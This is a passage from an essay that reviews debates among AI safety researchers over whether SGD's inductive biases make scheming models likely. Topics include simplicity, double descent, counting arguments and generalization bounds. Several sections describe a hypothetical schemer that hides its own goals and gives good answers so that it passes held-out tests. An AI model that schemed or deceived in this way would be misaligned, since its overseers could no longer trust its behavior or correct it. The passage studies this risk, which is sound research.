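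Hubinger worries about this preference because of mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Such a search can replace many separate rules with one compact procedure, so a preference for simplicity might favor it. The same preference might favor a simple stand-in for the intended objective, and perhaps deception. In his follow-up post, he adds that among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler, so the preference should not weaken as models grow.

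Hubinger agrees with Belrose and Pope that SGD does not pick at random among the functions that fit the training data, but they disagree about what else it favors. Belrose and Pope argue that the success of wide networks undermines the main reason to expect schemers, while Hubinger takes it as evidence of a pressure towards compact procedures, some of which could be dangerous.

The step from simplicity to optimizers is weak. One commenter on Hubinger's follow-up points out that two kinds of function can both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. Another argues that an optimizer is compact only if it can reuse the same instructions in a loop. In a basic feedforward network, each weight is used once per input, so a search with ten successive steps needs ten copies of the step in different layers, and training has to find each copy separately. This objection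 does not apply to recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also loop, by reading what it has already written.

### What the full argument needs

Neither side defends the complete claim that capacity pins down behavior in the way developers want. An argument for it would need four premises:

1. Larger networks generalize at least as well as smaller ones.
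2. They do so because training strongly prefers some fits to others.
3. This preference leaves essentially one behavior.
4. That behavior is the intended one, even where training did not test it.

### Larger networks and average error

The claim that larger networks do at least as well as smaller ones has good support as a rule of thumb about average test error. For instance, Vyas and colleagues' experiments with µP fit Belrose and Pope's description.

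"Never" is too strong without further conditions. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, networks near the interpolation threshold had higher test error than narrower ones. Those experiments did not test µP, but a rule for setting learning rates cannot remove this peak in every case. In linear regression trained from zero weights, every step size that converges gives the same final fit, and test error still peaks near the threshold.

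The other exceptions have different causes. Kim and colleagues' largest language model did worse than a smaller one under the usual weight decay. In Sagawa and colleagues' hair-color task, average error fell as the model grew, but error on the worst group more than doubled. Worst-group error is more relevant than average error to concerns about rare but serious misbehavior.

### How much of the improvement comes from a preference

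Something other than the training data must determine which exact fit a model learns. For linear models, the minimum-norm theorem identifies which fit training selects. The evidence for networks is less direct, but gradient descent found better fits than random sampling did, and random sampling did much better than chance. The preference for some fits over others therefore comes partly from the architecture, consistent with Hubinger's description of an implicit prior that the architecture and SGD impose together.

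Hubinger goes further and attributes all the gains past the interpolation threshold to this prior. This makes double descent central to his case, and in his first post he calls it "a highly universal phenomenon in modern deep learning". The researchers claim less in their own summary, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, where Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) say that it occurs in image classification with label noise and in machine translation. Rohin Shah was not convinced that it is always present. A commenter on Hubinger's follow-up accepted that the effect is real in some situations, but not that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. Later experiments support this caution, since the peak often failed to appear with clean labels.

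Another commenter objects that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than necessary. With early stopping, the commenter says, performance improves steadily with model size, so there is no second regime to explain. The commenter thinks larger model families and a better preference both improve performance smoothly across all sizes. The claim about early stopping is nearly right for Nakkiran and colleagues' results, although one of their networks kept its peak. Hubinger's answer, in his post, is that the preference also matters a great deal when training is short, because the model has not yet learned much from the data. He thinks it matters little only at the threshold.

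Hubinger's answer defends the claim that the preference exists but weakens the inference from double descent. If the preference operates at every size, a second fall in test error is not needed to show that it exists, and steady improvement does not show that it gets stronger with size. Larger models may improve only because they capture more of the pattern, as language models do in a single pass through their training text.

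Hubinger suspects that a Bayesian learner, which combines a prior preference with how well each hypothesis fits the data, would also show double descent as its set of hypotheses grows. It would first find hypotheses that fit better and then, after reaching an exact fit, ones with higher prior probability. A commenter replies that such a learner weighs the prior from the beginning and might never choose to memorize the noise. This happens in Hastie and colleagues' regression model with independent features, where the best ridge penalty corresponds to a Bayesian prior on the weights and removes both the exact fit and the second descent.

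### One preferred behavior or many

Training can strongly favor one behavior over each alternative that fits the data and still end at one of the alternatives if there are many of them. Suppose a behavior becomes half as likely with each additional bit needed to describe it. If the intended behavior takes 20 bits, it is 1,024 times as likely as any particular alternative that takes 30. But its probability is only 51 percent against 1,000 such alternatives together, and 0.1 percent against a million. We therefore need to know both how strong the preference is and how many alternatives fit the data.

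Extra capacity makes the preference matter more. Another commenter on Hubinger's follow-up observes that singling out one fit takes more information in a larger model, but the same training data provide no more than before. The preference or chance then determines which of the remaining fits the model learns.

Chance often determines part of what a network learns. In linear models, random starting weights still influence predictions after training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that had nearly equal test accuracy but differed when the images changed, and Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that language models trained on scarce data would still disagree at infinite size. Separate runs do converge in some settings, such as when very wide feature-learning networks are trained on fresh data for a fixed number of steps. So the premise holds in some settings, mostly for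 inputs like the training data.

Convergence between runs would also support Hubinger's argument as much as his critics', because every run could converge on the same unintended behavior, as in the earlier two-feature example.

### Three meanings of "simple"

People usually argue that training favors the intended behavior because it favors simple functions and simple functions are right. But "simple" can mean that the weight vector is short, that the output changes slowly as the input changes, or that a short program can compute the function. Even in a small example, the function that is simplest in one of these senses can differ from the one that is simplest in another.

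Suppose the training data are two points, with targets 1 at x = π/2 and −1 at x = −π/2. To fit them, a linear model with features sin x and 3 sin 5x must satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, the same equation as in the two-feature example. All three functions in the table fit both points.

| Function | Length of weight vector | Steepest slope | Prediction at x = π/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sin x + 0.9 sin 5x | 0.32 | 4.6 | −0.57 |
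| sin x | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 if x is positive, otherwise −1 | Not available with these features | Infinite | 1 |

The first function has the shortest weight vector and is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero weights. The second is the smoothest of the three. The third needs only one comparison, so it has the shortest description in many programming languages, but it jumps at zero. The three disagree at π/4, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of their answers there.

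A comment on Hubinger's follow-up makes the same point about common training techniques. A penalty on squared weights makes a model smoother but doesn't shorten its description. Quantization shortens the description by storing weights with fewer bits, without making the model smoother. Hubinger's case for mesa-optimizers is about short descriptions, so it doesn't follow if SGD favors smooth functions.

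Hubinger also risks making the claim true by definition. In a footnote, he says that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalizes better must be simpler. If "simpler" is defined this way, the success of larger models cannot be evidence about their norm, their smoothness or the length of their code. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about arguments that schemers are simpler because they can have simpler goals. If we choose a description language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely".

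### What the theorems connect to generalization

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that newer explanations of generalization use "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. In the classical theorems it means the low capacity of a whole class of models, whereas in the newer explanations it describes the one model that training selects. They know of no theorem that connects this second kind of simplicity to good generalization in a comparable way, and they argue that using the same word for both hides the gap.

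The first section's bound for a list of 1,000 functions fixed in advance shows the difference. Only the length of the list affects the guarantee, so it is the same whether the list contains short formulas or 1,000 tables of random answers that nobody could compress. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, bounds based on the norm of a trained network's weights use that norm to pick out a class and then apply the same kind of theorem to it. These bounds are also usually too loose to be informative when the network fits its training data exactly.

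The best reply comes from the compression bounds that Wilson favors, because they do give a guarantee for an individual model. If we fix an encoding in advance, and a network that fits 50,000 examples exactly then compresses to 5,000 bits, its true error is at most about 19 percent, with 95 percent probability. This holds whether or not the world is simple, and we can measure the file's length instead of assuming it. The dependence on the encoding is also a small problem, since listing 1,000 encodings beforehand and using whichever gives the shortest file adds only about 10 bits.

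Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen encoding, so its tightness depends on an assumption about the learning problem. The bound still holds for a network that someone has already trained and compressed, but it doesn't establish why training produced such a network or whether the next one will be compressible too.

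Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that produce simple patterns. A more modest approach is to look for structure in one domain at a time, such as the statistical regularities of natural images. They also cite recent work by Teney and others, who argue that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tables of data.

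Even a complete justification would not settle the question of scheming, because all these bounds concern error on the distribution that supplied the training examples. A schemer and an honest system that give the same answers on that distribution have the same true error, and the bound holds for both. Simple structure in photographs or text also gives no reason to think that the behavior developers want is the simplest way to continue the pattern outside that distribution.

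Belrose and Pope cite John Miller and colleagues as finding that training performance predicts test performance even when the test set looks quite different from the training data. A commenter notes that Miller's plots appear to compare performance on ordinary test data with performance on shifted test data, which is weaker support for the claim about training performance. A strong correlation across many models is also compatible with the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between networks with equal test accuracy.

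### Counting with weights

Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. Suppose the data lie on a line. Only one function is that line, while many functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for comments and other material that has no effect. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization too. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value.

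This reply defeats the parody as an objection to weighted counts. The small network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 showed the same effect, since choosing weight settings at random gave the simplest function far more often than choosing functions at random. The addition example relies on a count of functions, so it cannot refute an argument based on counts of weight settings or programs.

In Byrnes's version, simplicity still favors schemers. The specification "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and almost any goal it produces will be bad. A system with any such goal can solve every training problem by scheming.

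One of the essay's two authors replied that weighting programs by length is no longer indifference, because it builds in a substantive assumption about what is likely. The same author saw no reason why arguments about idealized computers should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating each bit of the program as a fair coin flip. He agreed that counting functions directly doesn't work, and said he was using program length only as a simple framework to show the error. Another critic said that in practice nobody knows enough about networks' weight settings to count the ones that produce scheming.

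A reviewer of the essay asked what counting generalizations adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another participant replied that one multiplies each count by its probability, and that bad generalizations far outweigh good ones under every reasonable weighting he could define. The reviewer asked why that reasoning would not also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't include.

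The reviewer's example was a game-playing system that Langosco and others trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data. The example counts against the view that training can never pin down an intended goal, though training on the original data pinned down the wrong one. Byrnes thought the example provided little evidence about scheming, because such a system is far from able to plan a deception.

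### A schemer would pass the test

In his reply to Belrose and Pope on the comparison between overfitting and scheming, Carlsmith grants that, before anyone had tried, his reasoning would have given substantial weight to SGD overfitting, but he denies that this discredits the reasoning. If we know only that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is reasonable to think he likely ate at a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that he went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we know more about his hobbies but not much more about what he eats.

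To use networks' success at generalizing as evidence against scheming, we need a property that SGD favors and schemers lack. Carlsmith considers whether SGD favors models that behave alike on training and test data. A schemer does behave alike on both, because it pursues its own goal throughout and gives good answers as a means to that goal. Researchers know that overfitting is uncommon because overfitted networks fail on held-out data, but a competent schemer would do well on that data, so the same tests cannot show that scheming is uncommon.

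Belrose and Pope do propose such properties. They say that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to carry out. They also say networks favor functions whose outputs change little as inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. These properties would be evidence against scheming if they hold for capable systems. The smoothness measurements described earlier give the second claim only limited support, because they covered only regions around training images.

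Deception may also take more computation than honesty. Byrnes accepts that it does, since the system must keep track of both the truth and its story. But he thinks that assuming a very capable AI system already means assuming it can plan and deceive, so it no longer matters how rare that ability is among random networks. Carlsmith gives the extra reasoning more weight than the supposed simplicity of a schemer's goals. He also says that good evidence about which models SGD tends to produce would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

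Two further arguments in Carlsmith's report depend on the path training takes. A model might acquire a long-term goal early on for unrelated reasons and begin to scheme once it understood its situation. Or training might push the model towards the nearest goal that earns full reward, and this could be a schemer's goal because schemers' goals are so varied. Carlsmith says that this variety plays some part in both arguments, but that neither is just a restatement of the counting argument. Refuting the counting argument would therefore not refute them.

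### The 2026 exchange

When the debate resumed on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, it began from Bertrand's paradox, one of the puzzles that Belrose and Pope mention. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a chord of the circle picked at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats its own options as equally likely, so "at random" has no single meaning until we specify how to pick the chord. On this view, counting an AI system's possible goals has the same defect, because training selects weights, and equally likely weights can make some goals much more likely than others.

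A critic replied that the choice of method hardly matters. The critic argued that some of the possible weight settings for a gigantic transformer would produce a superintelligent system, but that only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly, and that we could raise that fraction only by building very specific information into how we sample the weights.

The reply was an analogy with biology. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that produces safe behavior as reliably as natural selection produces legs. By the end, the skeptic accepted that a count provides some evidence, though less the further it is from how developers train real systems. The critic agreed that almost all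 the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.
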